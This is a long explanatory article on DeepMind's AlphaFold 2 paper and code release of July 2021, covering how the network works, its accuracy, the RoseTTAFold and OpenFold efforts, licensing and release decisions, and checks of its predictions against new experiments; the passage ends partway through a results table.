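# The AlphaFold 2 paper and code release of July 2021

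## What did the July 2021 paper report, and how does AlphaFold 2 work?

AlphaFold 2 is a neural network that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the order of the amino acids in its chain. DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory in London, entered it in an international test of prediction methods in 2020. It published the method in *Nature* on 15 July 2021, with code and a trained network. The paper, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* by Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), reports that AlphaFold 2's typical backbone error in that test was smaller than the width of a carbon atom. On the same day, *Science* published a paper on RoseTTAFold, an academic system that built on DeepMind's earlier outline of the AlphaFold 2 approach.

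A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, mostly of twenty kinds. All residues share the same few backbone atoms, including a central carbon (the alpha carbon, or Cα), and differ in the side chain attached to it. In the cell the chain folds into a shape that largely determines which molecules the protein can bind and which reactions it can speed up. Sequences are now cheap to read, but laboratories determine shapes by X-ray crystallography, cryo-electron microscopy or nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which *FAFE* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes as slow, expensive and dependent on pure, stable samples of the protein. Jumper and colleagues estimate that one structure takes months to years of work. By 2021 laboratories had determined the structures of around 100,000 distinct proteins, while billions of sequences were known. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction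 for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that even for human proteins, experimental structures covered only 17% of residues. The Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive, holds these experimental structures and supplied most of the data AlphaFold 2 was trained on.

A protein has too many possible shapes to find the right one by trying them all. Hayduk (2026), in *The Annotated AlphaFold2*, retells Cyrus Levinthal's 1969 argument that if each residue could take three positions, a chain of 100 residues would have 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, yet real proteins fold in milliseconds. Some researchers therefore tried to simulate the physical forces that guide folding, but this took too much computation even for proteins of moderate size. Others looked for clues in evolution.

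Evolution can indicate which residues in a protein touch. Related proteins in different species tend to keep the same fold while their sequences drift apart. If a positively charged residue at position 20 touches a negatively charged one at position 75, a mutation that reverses the charge at position 20 weakens the contact. Natural selection then favours a second mutation at position 75 that restores it. Over many species the two positions change together, although they are 55 places apart in the chain. To find such pairs, researchers line up the sequences of a protein's relatives in a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), with one relative in each row and one position in each column, and look for columns that change together.

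Since 1994 a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction) has measured how accurately methods predict protein structures. Every two years the organisers hand out sequences whose structures are not yet public, so research groups cannot tune their methods to the answers. Independent assessors then compare the groups' predictions with the experimental structures. According to the review *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, accuracy improved slowly from the mid-1990s until 2016, with difficult proteins remaining out of reach, and then rose markedly in 2018 and especially in 2020, when groups turned to deep learning. DeepMind's first system, AlphaFold 1, competed in 2018. AlphaFold 2, its entry for CASP14 in 2020, is a completely different model.

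### How accurate were the predictions?

AlphaFold 2's victory at CASP14 was already well known by July 2021. *AlphaFold 2 is here*, a post on the Oxford research group blog Blopig, found that the paper's main text contained little the field had not known for nearly a year, and that the new material was in the code and the very detailed supplement on the architecture. The main paper did, however, give exact figures for the CASP14 result and add a second, larger test.

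The paper's main measure of accuracy is a root-mean-square deviation. To calculate it, one lays the predicted structure over the experimental one, measures the distance between each Cα atom's predicted and experimental positions, squares the distances, averages them and takes the square root. Distances are in ångströms (Å), ten-billionths of a metre. Because of the squaring, a few badly placed residues can dominate the score, so Jumper and colleagues used a variant that leaves out the worst-fitting 5%. They align the structures, keep the 95% of Cα atoms with the smallest errors, align again on those, and go through this five times. In a chain of 100 residues with 95 errors of 1 Å and five of 20 Å, the ordinary score would be about 4.6 Å and the trimmed one 1 Å. The trimming guards against artefacts in the experimental structures, but Jumper and colleagues concede that the discarded residues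 will sometimes contain real prediction errors.

On the 87 protein domains of CASP14 (a domain is a part of a protein that folds as a unit), AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 Å (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.16 Å). The next best method's median error was 2.8 Å (2.7 to 4.0 Å). For comparison, a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. With side chains included, the median errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å, respectively. This is the strongest evidence in the paper because the test was blind and the confidence intervals for backbone error are far apart.

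For the second test, DeepMind used structures that the PDB released after 30 April 2018, the cut-off for AlphaFold 2's training data. Many new structures closely resemble old ones, so the main result covers only the 3,144 chains with no close template (a known structure of a similar protein) in the training set. The filter removed any chain that had a match there with more than 40% sequence identity over more than 1% of the chain's length. The median backbone error was 1.46 Å (1.40 to 1.56 Å). This is higher than the CASP14 error, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The second test scored whole chains, so it counted a large error if two domains were each folded perfectly but sat at the wrong angle to each other. It also excluded NMR structures, chains with fewer than 80 resolved residues and chains longer than 1,400 residues.

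Each model took about a minute on one graphics processor to predict the structure of a 384-residue protein, not counting the search for related sequences.

### From sequences to a table of residue pairs

AlphaFold 2 starts from the protein's sequence, an MSA, and up to four templates where the PDB has any. Standard search programs assemble the MSA from several sequence databases. DeepMind's team built one of these, the Big Fantastic Database, for the purpose from about 2.2 billion protein sequences. Removing it lowered the mean score on CASP14 proteins by 0.4 points on a 100-point scale, and removing another database, MGnify, lowered it by 0.7. Removing both lowered it by 6.1, which suggests that either could largely substitute for the other. A small number of proteins with few known relatives depended heavily on having at least one of the two.

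From these inputs the network builds two tables. The first, the MSA representation, has a row for each sequence and a column for each residue. The second, the pair representation, has an entry for every pair of residues and gradually stores information about how the two are related. DeepMind (2021) described the aim of this first stage as producing a pair representation that is informative about which residues are close together in space. Each entry is a list of numbers, 256 in the MSA table and 128 in the pair table. These sizes are AlphaFold 2's default settings, which DP Technology (2021), a Beijing company that trained its own version of the network, kept in its published code.

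The two tables then pass through 48 blocks, which the paper calls Evoformer blocks. Each block mainly uses attention, an operation that updates each entry of a table with a weighted average of information from other entries. The network computes the weights from the entries' contents. Within the MSA table, attention runs along the rows (between residues of one sequence) and down the columns (between sequences). The pair table influences the row step, so that residues that already appear close exchange more information.

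Information also flows from the sequence alignment to the pair table. For residues i and j, the network multiplies the numbers in column i with those in column j within each sequence, averages the products over all sequences, and uses the result to update entry (i, j) of the pair table. The average depends on whether the two columns vary together or independently, so it carries the same evolutionary clue as before, but the network learns which statistic to use. AlphaFold 2 repeats this step in every block, whereas earlier work applied such a step only once.

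The pair table then needs to become consistent with itself, because most tables of distances do not correspond to any object in space. Take three residues A, B and C, with A and B 5 Å apart and B and C 4 Å apart. By the triangle inequality the distance from A to C can be at most 5 + 4 = 9 Å and at least 5 − 4 = 1 Å. If the table implies 20 Å, at least one of its three entries is wrong. The Evoformer therefore updates each pair with the help of the two other sides of every triangle to which it belongs. One form of this update is

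change in z(i, j) = Σₖ a(i, k) × b(j, k)

where z(i, j) is the entry for the pair, a and b are learned transformations of the other entries, and the sum runs over every third residue k. (The full version adds some scaling and gating.) A second form uses attention over the same triangles. Networks with only one of the two already reach high accuracy, but the combination does better.

These updates don't force the table to obey the triangle inequality. In the blog post *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, AlQuraishi (2021), a biologist who had reviewed the manuscript, considers this one of AlphaFold 2's most instructive ideas. Many groups, including his own, had tried to impose the inequality as a mathematical constraint. DeepMind only made it easy for information to pass between the three sides of a triangle, and let the network learn the rest from data.

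### From the table to atoms

AlphaFold 1 predicted distances between residues, and a separate procedure then searched for coordinates that fit them. AlphaFold 2 produces the coordinates itself, in a second stage called the structure module. The module treats each residue as a rigid body with a position and an orientation, together called a frame. All the frames start at the same point with the same orientation, and the module moves them into place over eight rounds.

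In each round the residues exchange information through invariant point attention. How much residue i takes from residue j depends on a score with three parts:

score(i, j) = match of their features + bias from z(i, j) − weighted squared distance between their points

The points in the last term are a handful of positions that each residue generates relative to its own frame. If the points from i and j are close together, the penalty is small and the two residues exchange more information. Rotating the whole protein doesn't change the distances between points, so the scores stay the same. This is the invariance in the name, and it means the network doesn't have to learn the same protein again in every orientation. After the exchange, the module computes a small rotation and shift for each frame. Another component predicts the side-chain angles, while bond lengths and most bond angles come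 from standard chemical tables.

During these rounds the module treats neighbouring residues as if they were not joined, a representation the paper calls a "residue gas". The chain can break while its parts move into place, which avoids the difficult geometry of moving one piece of a closed loop without disturbing the others. A later training phase penalises broken bonds, and a conventional physics program corrects what remains. This correction removes impossible contacts between atoms but does not improve the structure's accuracy by the usual scores.

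The network then feeds its output back into its input and runs again, up to three more times, which the paper calls recycling. To see how the predicted structure develops, Jumper and colleagues trained a separate structure module for each of the 48 blocks and used it to produce a structure after every block, 192 in all over the four passes. For LmrP, a protein of 408 residues, the right fold appeared within the first few blocks. For Orf8, a small protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, the network rearranged the structure repeatedly and needed nearly its full depth.

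### How the network learns

Training requires a number that says how wrong a predicted structure is. Comparing raw coordinates would not do, since a perfect prediction that happened to be upside down would score badly. Comparing only distances between atoms would not do either, because a protein and its mirror image have the same distances. The paper's answer is the frame-aligned point error (FAPE). For each residue i, one lays its predicted frame over its true frame and measures how far every atom j then lies from where it should be:

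d(i, j) = ‖ Tᵢ⁻¹xⱼ − Sᵢ⁻¹yⱼ ‖

Here Tᵢ and xⱼ are the predicted frame and atom position, Sᵢ and yⱼ the true ones, and applying the inverse of a frame gives the atom's position as measured from that residue. The loss caps each error at 10 Å, averages over all frames and atoms, and divides by 10 Å to give a number between 0 and 1:

FAPE = (1 / 10 Å) × average of min(d(i, j), 10 Å)

Both constants are in the default settings that DP Technology reproduced. For example, if three atoms have errors of 1, 3 and 14 Å in a single frame, the cap reduces the last to 10 Å, the average is (1 + 3 + 10) / 3 = 4.67 Å, and the loss is 0.467. Without the cap, the loss would be 0.6. The cap keeps a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating training, but it also means that reducing the third atom's error from 14 to 12 Å does not lower the loss. Hayduk notes that training drops the cap for the backbone in 10%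 of batches, which lets the network learn something from large errors.

Training also uses several auxiliary losses alongside FAPE. For one of them, the network must restore about 15% of the entries in the MSA, which have been hidden or altered, much as language models learn by restoring missing words. This encourages the network to learn how positions vary together without being given a formula for it.

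The PDB is small by the standards of machine learning, so DeepMind added to the training data with a procedure called self-distillation. The team first trained a network on experimental structures, used it to predict structures for 355,993 sequences, most of which had no experimental structure, and kept the high-confidence predictions. It then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of the examples from these predictions and 25% from the PDB. The new network could improve on the first because it had to produce the same structures from less information, using thinned-out MSAs and cropped chains instead of full alignments. According to the paper, self-distillation improved accuracy considerably.

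### Confidence scores

AlphaFold 2 estimates the accuracy of each structure at every residue, using a score from 0 to 100 called the pLDDT. This score is a prediction of the lDDT, a standard measure of how well a predicted structure reproduces the distances between a residue and its neighbours. A small part of the network learns to predict the lDDT during training, when the true score is known. Users commonly take a pLDDT above 90 to mean that the structure is highly accurate at that residue, and one above 70 to mean that the backbone is generally correct.

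On 10,795 chains from the later PDB set, the correlation between predicted and true scores was 0.76. The fitted line was almost the diagonal (true score = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17), so chains with a pLDDT of 90 had a true score of about 88.6 on average. The pLDDT is thus close to unbiased, but it accounts for only about 58% of the variation between chains, and the predicted structure of a single protein can be noticeably better or worse than its score. Because pLDDT is a local measure, it is also a poor guide to whether two distant domains are positioned correctly relative to each other. The paper also gives a separate estimate of the overall shape's accuracy, with a correlation of 0.85.

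### Which components mattered?

To find out what each part of the network contributed, DeepMind retrained it with parts removed (ablation) and scored the versions on the CASP14 domains and on 2,261 later PDB chains. Jumper and colleagues conclude that many mechanisms contribute to the result and no single one explains it.

AlQuraishi was most surprised by the result for invariant point attention, which many had expected to be the most important part of the system. Removing it alone reduced accuracy very little, but removing it together with recycling reduced accuracy a lot, probably because both refine a rough structure and either can compensate for the loss of the other. The evidence suggests that removing recycling alone also reduced accuracy. The paper reports a marked gain from recycling, and although AlQuraishi thought that dropping it made almost no difference, a reader commenting under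 his post saw a large drop in the same plot. The hidden-entry task helped most for proteins with few known relatives, but it did not help when only a single sequence was available.

### Limits stated in the paper

Accuracy falls substantially when the MSA has fewer than about 30 sequences at a typical position, while going beyond 100 brings only small gains. These counts give less weight to near-duplicate sequences. Jumper and colleagues suspect that the network needs the MSA to find the rough fold early on, but can then refine it without relying much on the MSA.

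AlphaFold 2 also predicts the protein without its surroundings. It was trained to produce the structure most likely to appear in the PDB, which often makes up for the missing context. For one CASP14 protein, it arranged the side chains correctly around a zinc ion that it does not model. It also does well on proteins that join with copies of themselves. It is much weaker on chains whose shape depends mainly on contact with different proteins, such as a segment that bridges two parts of a large complex and has few contacts within itself.

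In the paper, DeepMind expected a future system for whole complexes to remove this last difficulty. It released a multi-chain version later in 2021, but complexes of antibodies with their targets remained hard to predict. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to FAPE. They show that when one chain is rotated by an angle θ from its correct position relative to another, the rotational part of the loss grows roughly as sin(θ/2). The curve flattens as θ approaches 180°, so the worst placements give the weakest signal for correction, and most of the predictions in their antibody test set were off by more than 90°. After they retrained the network with a loss that rises steadily with the angle, 52.3% of its predictions met the usual standard for an acceptable complex, nearly three times the original share.

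## Why was the code released, and what did the release contain?

DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2 more than seven months before it released the code. Its 30 November 2020 post, *AlphaFold*, presented the CASP14 result as the solution to a 50-year-old challenge in biology. The next day, the team outlined the network to the CASP14 conference in a roughly 30-minute talk. The team promised to publish a full paper and make the software available to researchers but said little else, according to a *Nature* news story by Ewen Callaway, reprinted by Portside as *Deep Mind's AI for Protein Structure Is Coming to the Masses*. Researchers did not know when they would get the software or on what terms.

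David Baker, a biochemist at the University of Washington whose group had come second at CASP14, told Callaway there was "doom and gloom" among academics. He asked how anyone could keep working on a problem that someone else had solved without disclosing the solution. Minkyung Baek, a computational chemist in his group, said, "I felt like I lost my job at the time". DeepMind worked with a few chosen partners before the release, including the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative in Geneva, but most structural biologists had to wait.

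DeepMind submitted its paper to *Nature* on 11 May 2021. In June, while the paper was still under review, Baker's group opened a public server for its own system, RoseTTAFold. For about a month, RoseTTAFold was the most accurate program that outsiders could use. *Nature* accepted DeepMind's paper on 12 July and put the unedited manuscript online on 15 July, the same day *Science* published the RoseTTAFold paper.

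### RoseTTAFold

Baker did not hide the debt to DeepMind. "Our work is really based on their advances," he said in a remark that GeekWire's *New protein folding technology* reports. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five ideas from the CASP14 talk:

- start from the MSA itself, not from statistics computed from it;
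- use attention instead of convolution, an operation that mainly combines neighbouring entries of a table and so copes less well with residues far apart in the chain;
- pass information back and forth between a sequence table and a table of residue pairs;
- refine the atomic coordinates directly, with a kind of network whose output turns when the input turns;
- train all the parts together, working back from the errors in the final coordinates.

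The talk did not give enough detail to copy the network, so the group tried many ways of connecting the parts. It first built a network with two tracks, one for the sequence alignment and one for the distances between residues. This network already did considerably better than trRosetta, the method behind the group's CASP14 entries. Baek and her colleagues then added a track for the three-dimensional coordinates of the backbone and let information flow among all three tracks throughout the network. A rough structure can influence the distances, which can influence how the network processes the alignment. In AlphaFold 2, coordinates appear only at the end of each pass. RoseTTAFold's three-track version beat the two-track version when both had identical training sets and similar components, so the coordinate track probably accounts for the gain.

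The group had far less computing power than DeepMind. Its graphics processors (GPUs) lacked the memory to train on whole large proteins, so the group trained the network on pairs of segments with 260 residues in total. To predict a whole protein, RoseTTAFold averages its output over many such pairs. One version passes the predicted distances and orientations to PyRosetta, a conventional modelling program, which builds the full structure with side chains. The other version, which was somewhat less accurate, produces backbone coordinates directly.

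On the CASP14 proteins, RoseTTAFold did better than every entry except AlphaFold 2. That comparison was not blind, because the structures were known by then. Baek and colleagues therefore also entered it in CAMEO, a continuous test that sends prediction servers the sequences of structures newly submitted to the PDB. On 69 medium and hard proteins between 15 May and 19 June 2021, it outperformed every other server, but AlphaFold 2 had no public server and was not included. UW Medicine's press release, *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all*, states that the group had "largely recreated" DeepMind's performance, but the *Science* paper describes the accuracy as "still not as good as AlphaFold2". It suggests smaller models, a different architecture or loss, and less computation per prediction as possible reasons. Baek also pointed out that her lab had no deep-learning engineers.

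RoseTTAFold was still accurate enough to be useful in the laboratory. X-ray crystallography records only part of the information needed to calculate a structure, and researchers often supply the rest from a similar structure that is already known. Baek and colleagues took four data sets for which this had failed and solved all four with RoseTTAFold's predictions, while predictions from trRosetta did not work for any of them. Because the network was trained on separate segments, it could also predict from their sequences how two or three different proteins fit together, often very close to the experimental structure, whereas DeepMind's July release was built for single chains. Baker told Callaway that by mid-July around 500 people had submitted more than 5,000 proteins to the server. According to UW Medicine, over 140 research teams downloaded the code soon after it went online.

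### Did competition bring the release forward?

The dates do not support the idea that RoseTTAFold forced DeepMind to publish. DeepMind promised a paper and software in December 2020, before RoseTTAFold existed. It submitted the paper on 11 May, four days before RoseTTAFold's first CAMEO test and about a month before the public server opened. By then, DeepMind was also preparing free access to predictions. In *Putting the power of AlphaFold into the world's hands*, a post for the opening of the AlphaFold database on 22 July 2021, DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis thanked the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) for working closely with his team "for the past few months".

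Competition may still have affected the exact date. *Nature* published the paper only three days after accepting it, without waiting to edit the manuscript, so it appeared at the same time as the competing paper in *Science*. But *Nature* could equally have moved fast because the field had been waiting so long, and the speed is unlikely to have gained DeepMind more than a few weeks.

It is harder to judge why DeepMind released the network itself, since it could have kept its promise of access without doing so. On the day of publication, Kahn (2021) reported in *DeepMind unveils how it solved a 50-year-old scientific challenge* that the company had earlier considered an interface through which academics, and possibly drug companies, could request predictions. By July, such an interface alone would have compared badly with RoseTTAFold, whose code and weights were available for download. This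 gave DeepMind a reason to release more, but there is no direct evidence that it changed the decision. DeepMind's published account gives no date for the decision to release the weights, which would be needed to settle the question.

### DeepMind's reasons

In a statement on 15 July, which Kahn quotes, Hassabis said that DeepMind had promised "broad, free access to the scientific community" and that the release was the first step towards it.

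*How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) explains the decision more fully. While preparing for CASP14, DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields including biology, biosecurity, bioethics and human rights. The team initially worried that AlphaFold 2 might help someone cause harm, by accident or on purpose. The discussions persuaded the team that the system would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins, because many practical barriers would remain. Many of the experts also argued that free and widespread access would bring the greatest benefit. DeepMind's internal review committee then endorsed the open release.

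DeepMind had considered leaving out predictions in which AlphaFold 2 had low confidence. The experts it consulted convinced it to include them and to clearly label the confidence of each part, so that biologists could decide when to rely on a prediction. As of September 2022, DeepMind knew of no misuse.

Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote their account from inside DeepMind, after the release had proved popular, and they mention neither RoseTTAFold nor any commercial interest. Their account is good evidence that a review took place, but weaker evidence of how much each consideration counted. DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, already had a commercial interest when the code was released. On 24 February 2021, between the CASP14 talk and the submission to *Nature*, it had incorporated Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company inspired by AlphaFold 2 and headed by Hassabis. Alphabet did not announce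 the company until 4 November, so scientists who downloaded the code in July did not know that DeepMind had a sister company with plans for the same technology.

### What DeepMind released

The July release contained the inference code, which is the program that makes predictions, and the weights it needs. Kahn was therefore mistaken in writing that outside scientists would have to train the network themselves to get useful predictions. Blopig tried the code at once and confirmed that it worked on any protein, with "no small print this time". The code was an updated version of the CASP14 system, and *Enabling high-accuracy protein structure prediction at the proteome scale* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that it was equally accurate.

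The release contained ten sets of weights. Five came from the models used at CASP14, and DeepMind had trained the other five further so that they also estimate how reliable the overall arrangement of a protein is. One of these estimates, the predicted aligned error, is the expected error in the position of residue x when the predicted and true structures are aligned at residue y. A low error between residues in different domains indicates high confidence in how the domains are positioned relative to each other, which the pLDDT cannot show.

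The weights take up 3.5 gigabytes, but the sequence and structure databases that AlphaFold 2 searches are far larger. DeepMind supplied a script that downloads about 415 gigabytes of them, which unpack to 2.2 terabytes. For users with less space, there was a reduced set of databases that needed 600 gigabytes of disk. Soon afterwards DeepMind added a notebook on Google Colab, a service that runs code in a web browser, so that a biologist could paste in a sequence and get a structure without installing anything.

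DeepMind did not release the training code. The paper's supplement describes the training procedure and gives pseudocode (a step-by-step outline of each algorithm) for the network, but anyone who wanted to retrain AlphaFold 2 had to write their own training code, as OpenFold's developers later did.

DeepMind released the code under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use, but the weights under CC BY-NC 4.0, which does not. Callaway correctly reported that the source code was free even for companies, but it was of limited use to them because it cannot predict anything without weights, and they had no ready-made program for training their own. Companies could use the finished predictions in the AlphaFold database, whose licence allowed commercial use from the start, but they could not use DeepMind's weights to predict the structure of a new protein for a commercial project.

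DeepMind later removed this restriction. Google DeepMind's *Releases*, the change log of the original code repository, records that version 2.1.2 changed the licence of the weights from CC BY-NC 4.0 to CC BY 4.0, which allows commercial use with attribution. The weights stayed the same. The log gives no date for the change, but a copy of the repository at the Institut Pasteur in Paris included that version by 28 January 2022, so the ban on commercial use lasted six and a half months at most. The ban is consistent with a wish to keep a head start for Isomorphic Labs, but DeepMind lifted it less than three months after Alphabet announced the company, so it was not a lasting attempt to reserve AlphaFold 2 for Alphabet.

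### Running times

John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold 2 team, told Callaway that the released version was about 16 times faster than the one DeepMind had used at CASP14. Half of that factor of 16 is easy to trace. At CASP14 the network had run the main part of its computation eight times for each prediction, with different random selections from the MSA, a procedure called ensembling. DeepMind found afterwards that a single run lowered the average score on CASP14 domains by only 0.1 points out of 100. The rest probably came from a better compiler, the program that translates the code into instructions for the processor. Jumper and colleagues give these times for one model on one V100, a data-centre GPU:

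| Length of protein | With ensembling | Without ensembling |
|---|---|---|
| 256 residues | 4.8 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| 384 residues | 9.2 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| 2,500 residues | 18 hours | 2.1 hours |

A full AlphaFold 2 prediction takes longer than a single model run because it runs five models and keeps the structure with the highest confidence. For a protein of 384 residues, this takes about 5.5 minutes of GPU time, plus the database search on CPUs. The version of RoseTTAFold that predicts structures directly took about 10 minutes on a cheaper gaming GPU for proteins of under 400 residues, after a database search of about an hour and a half.

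Prediction time and memory use grow faster than protein length. A chain of 2,500 residues is 6.5 times as long as one of 384, but takes about 115 times as long to predict. Memory use grows roughly with the square of the length because of the pair table. A V100 GPU with 16 gigabytes could handle about 1,300 residues. By the same rule, 2,500 residues need (2,500 / 1,300)² ≈ 3.7 times as much memory, or about 59 gigabytes, and DeepMind reserved four such GPUs for a protein of that size, although only one did the computing.

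### AlphaFold 3 and later models

DeepMind, by then called Google DeepMind, was much less open with the next version. In May 2024 it and Isomorphic Labs published the AlphaFold 3 paper in *Nature* without the code. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins bind to other kinds of molecules, but researchers could use it only through a web server that restricted the types of prediction they could make. Many protested that they could not check the results properly or build on the method.

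The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) reports that the company partly gave way six months later, on 11 November 2024, when it released AlphaFold 3's code and made the weights available for non-commercial use. Anyone could download the weights of AlphaFold 2, but only academic researchers could get these, and they had to apply. Data Phoenix's *Google DeepMind has made the code and weights for AlphaFold 3 available* notes that the company decides which requests to approve. This time the ban on commercial use also covered the code.

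AlphaFold 3's stricter terms reflect a change in commercial position, not fear of misuse. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024) concludes that the system could be released safely and did not materially increase risk compared with other available tools. The company had reached much the same view of AlphaFold 2 in 2021. According to Data Phoenix, Google DeepMind justified the web server as a way to support research while protecting its commercial interests, and by 2024 Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 to design drugs and had agreements with Novartis and Eli Lilly.

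Isomorphic Labs has not released its newest models. In February 2026 it published a technical report on IsoDDE, its proprietary drug design engine, but not the code or weights. IsoDDE doubled AlphaFold 3's performance on a test of how well models predict the binding of small molecules to unfamiliar proteins.

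## Could other researchers reproduce the result?

Outsiders could rerun AlphaFold 2 immediately, but the release lacked the training code, so they had to write their own before they could train an equivalent network. An academic group did so and matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The predictions have also agreed well with new experiments, although about 10% of the residues predicted with very high confidence are more than 2 Å out of place.

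### Rerunning the released network

Two people who run AlphaFold 2 on the same protein can get slightly different structures. The program samples sequences at random from a large MSA, so the result depends partly on the random seed, the number that starts the random choices. The five models also differ because DeepMind trained them from different seeds, and some without templates.

Database versions matter too. Jumper and colleagues searched a December 2018 copy of MGnify and took templates from a May 2020 copy of the PDB. Newer copies contain more relatives of many proteins. The current PDB also contains the answers to CASP14, so a fair repeat of that test has to exclude templates released since then.

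For most proteins these differences have little effect. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2023), Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues compared 81 predictions they made without templates on their own installation with the corresponding entries in the AlphaFold database, which were made with templates. The median difference between the two sets was 0.54 Å, about half the median difference between either set and the experimental structures (1.15 Å).

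When DeepMind removed both the Big Fantastic Database and MGnify, the mean GDT score on CASP14 proteins fell by 6.1 points. Most proteins barely changed, but a few lost more than 20 points. (GDT depends on how many residues lie close to their experimental positions.) For a protein with few known relatives, a smaller database can leave the MSA too thin, and the same network can then produce a wrong structure.

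Some groups have used the randomness deliberately. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' overview of CASP16, describes how the Wallner group did best on antibody complexes at CASP15 in 2022. The group ran AlphaFold with many seeds, extra recycling and varied MSAs, and with parts of the network randomly switched off. At CASP16 in 2024, another group generated about 8,040 structures for each of many targets and shared them with the other participants. This helped some of the weaker groups but in general did not bring predictions closer to the experimental structures.

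### Training an equivalent network

DeepMind trained each model on 128 cores of TPU v3, Google's chip for neural networks. The first stage took about a week and covered around 10 million examples, each a stretch of 256 residues. A second stage, with stretches of 384 residues, took about four more days. Training one model therefore took roughly 34,000 core-hours, not counting the earlier network that supplied the predictions for self-distillation.

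OpenFold, whose senior author is AlQuraishi, is the most thorough attempt to repeat this. *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons for writing new training code: to adapt the network to other tasks, to study how it learns, and to test how well it handles unfamiliar kinds of protein. DeepMind had already shown the value of retraining by producing a version for protein complexes, but until recently nobody else could retrain the network.

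The OpenFold group first rewrote the network so that its calculations matched AlphaFold 2's exactly. OpenFold and AlphaFold 2 can run each other's weights, which is a strong check on the published description of the architecture. The group then assembled its own training data, using about 132,000 distinct protein chains from the PDB and about 270,000 MSAs, chosen from some 15 million, for self-distillation. Training took about 50,000 GPU-hours on 44 Nvidia A100s, or about seven weeks if all of them ran continuously.

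OpenFold and AlphaFold 2 had very similar accuracy on nearly 200 structures from CAMEO, the continuous test of prediction servers, but OpenFold's developers had also used these structures to choose which snapshots of the network to keep. CASP15 gives a cleaner comparison, because its targets came after OpenFold's training cut-off of December 2021. On 90 domains from that round, *OpenProteinSet*, the paper on the training data, reports a mean GDT of 73.8 for OpenFold (95% confidence interval 68.6 to 78.8) and 74.6 for AlphaFold 2 (69.7 to 79.2). The intervals are wide mostly because the domains differ in difficulty, so a domain-by-domain comparison is more informative. OpenFold did at least as well as AlphaFold 2 on exactly half of the domains.

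OpenFold was not a fully independent replication, because some of its training data came from AlphaFold 2. To avoid training a first network, the group used AlphaFold 2 to predict the structures for self-distillation. Later runs without self-distillation still reached high accuracy, so it is unlikely that OpenFold succeeded mainly by copying AlphaFold 2's output.

Ahdritz and colleagues started from the same sequence database as DeepMind but ended up with 270,262 MSAs for self-distillation instead of 355,993, probably because DeepMind's paper describes one filtering step ambiguously. Some of their training runs also got stuck at an lDDT of 0.30 to 0.35 (on a scale from 0 to 1), while normal runs quickly reached about 0.83. They could not tell whether the cause was a bug in their code or a property of AlphaFold 2's method.

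The OpenFold team made training more reliable by changing how large errors are capped. The original procedure caps them for all the proteins in 90% of training batches, so early in training most batches give the network little to learn from. OpenFold caps them for about 90% of the proteins within each batch. Of five runs with the old rule, two converged quickly, two converged late and one did not converge. All 15 runs with the new rule converged quickly, and final accuracy was almost the same.

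### Training on less data

OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy in the first 3% of its training time, which made it practical to do many short training runs on smaller data sets. Trained on 10,000 randomly chosen chains, 7.6% of the total, the network exceeded an lDDT of 0.81. With the full set and longer training, it peaked at 0.83. With only 1,000 chains it reached 0.64. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 1 had a median of 0.62 at CASP13, although the two figures were measured on different proteins.

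Removing whole kinds of protein from the training data lowered accuracy more than removing chains at random. The group used CATH, a classification of protein domains by shape, to leave out most of the known folds. On the CAMEO proteins, mean lDDT fell from 0.806 with all the available folds to 0.678 with 10% of them and 0.567 with 5%. Another version, trained almost entirely on proteins made of helices, still scored 0.689 on the same test. The network therefore seems to learn mostly from local patterns that recur in many folds, so it does not need to have seen a similar overall shape.

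These results should be read with some caution because the short runs did not learn the rarer local structures, and every version still had full MSAs, which themselves contain much information about structure. Ahdritz and colleagues hoped that a similar network might work for RNA, for which the PDB then held only 1,664 structures. CASP16 has not supported this so far. On its 42 RNA targets, almost all predictions were poor unless a related structure was known, and deep learning did no better than older methods.

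### Checking predictions against new experiments

When a prediction and a PDB entry disagree, the error may be in the PDB entry. In X-ray crystallography, the measurements produce a map of electron density in the crystal, and researchers fit a model of the atoms to it. Where the map is unclear, the model may be wrong. Some researchers had therefore suggested that AlphaFold 2's predictions might be more accurate than the PDB entries used to judge them.

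Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold 2's predictions directly with electron density maps. They took X-ray data for structures from December 2021 to May 2022, well after AlphaFold 2's training cut-off, and recalculated the maps without using the deposited models. They kept the 102 cases with the best fit to the data. They used AlphaFold predictions as starting points for the maps, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold 2.

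The deposited models fitted the maps much better than the predictions did, with a mean correlation of 0.86 against 0.56. Some predictions were slightly bent overall or had domains in the wrong relative position, but correcting for this raised the predictions' mean correlation only to 0.67.

The team also compared 926 pairs of experimental structures, in which the same protein had crystallised in two different arrangements, to see how large an error matters. The differences within each pair give a rough idea of how much a protein's shape varies with its surroundings.

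| Residues compared | Median Cα difference | More than 2 Å apart |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| Prediction, pLDDT 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
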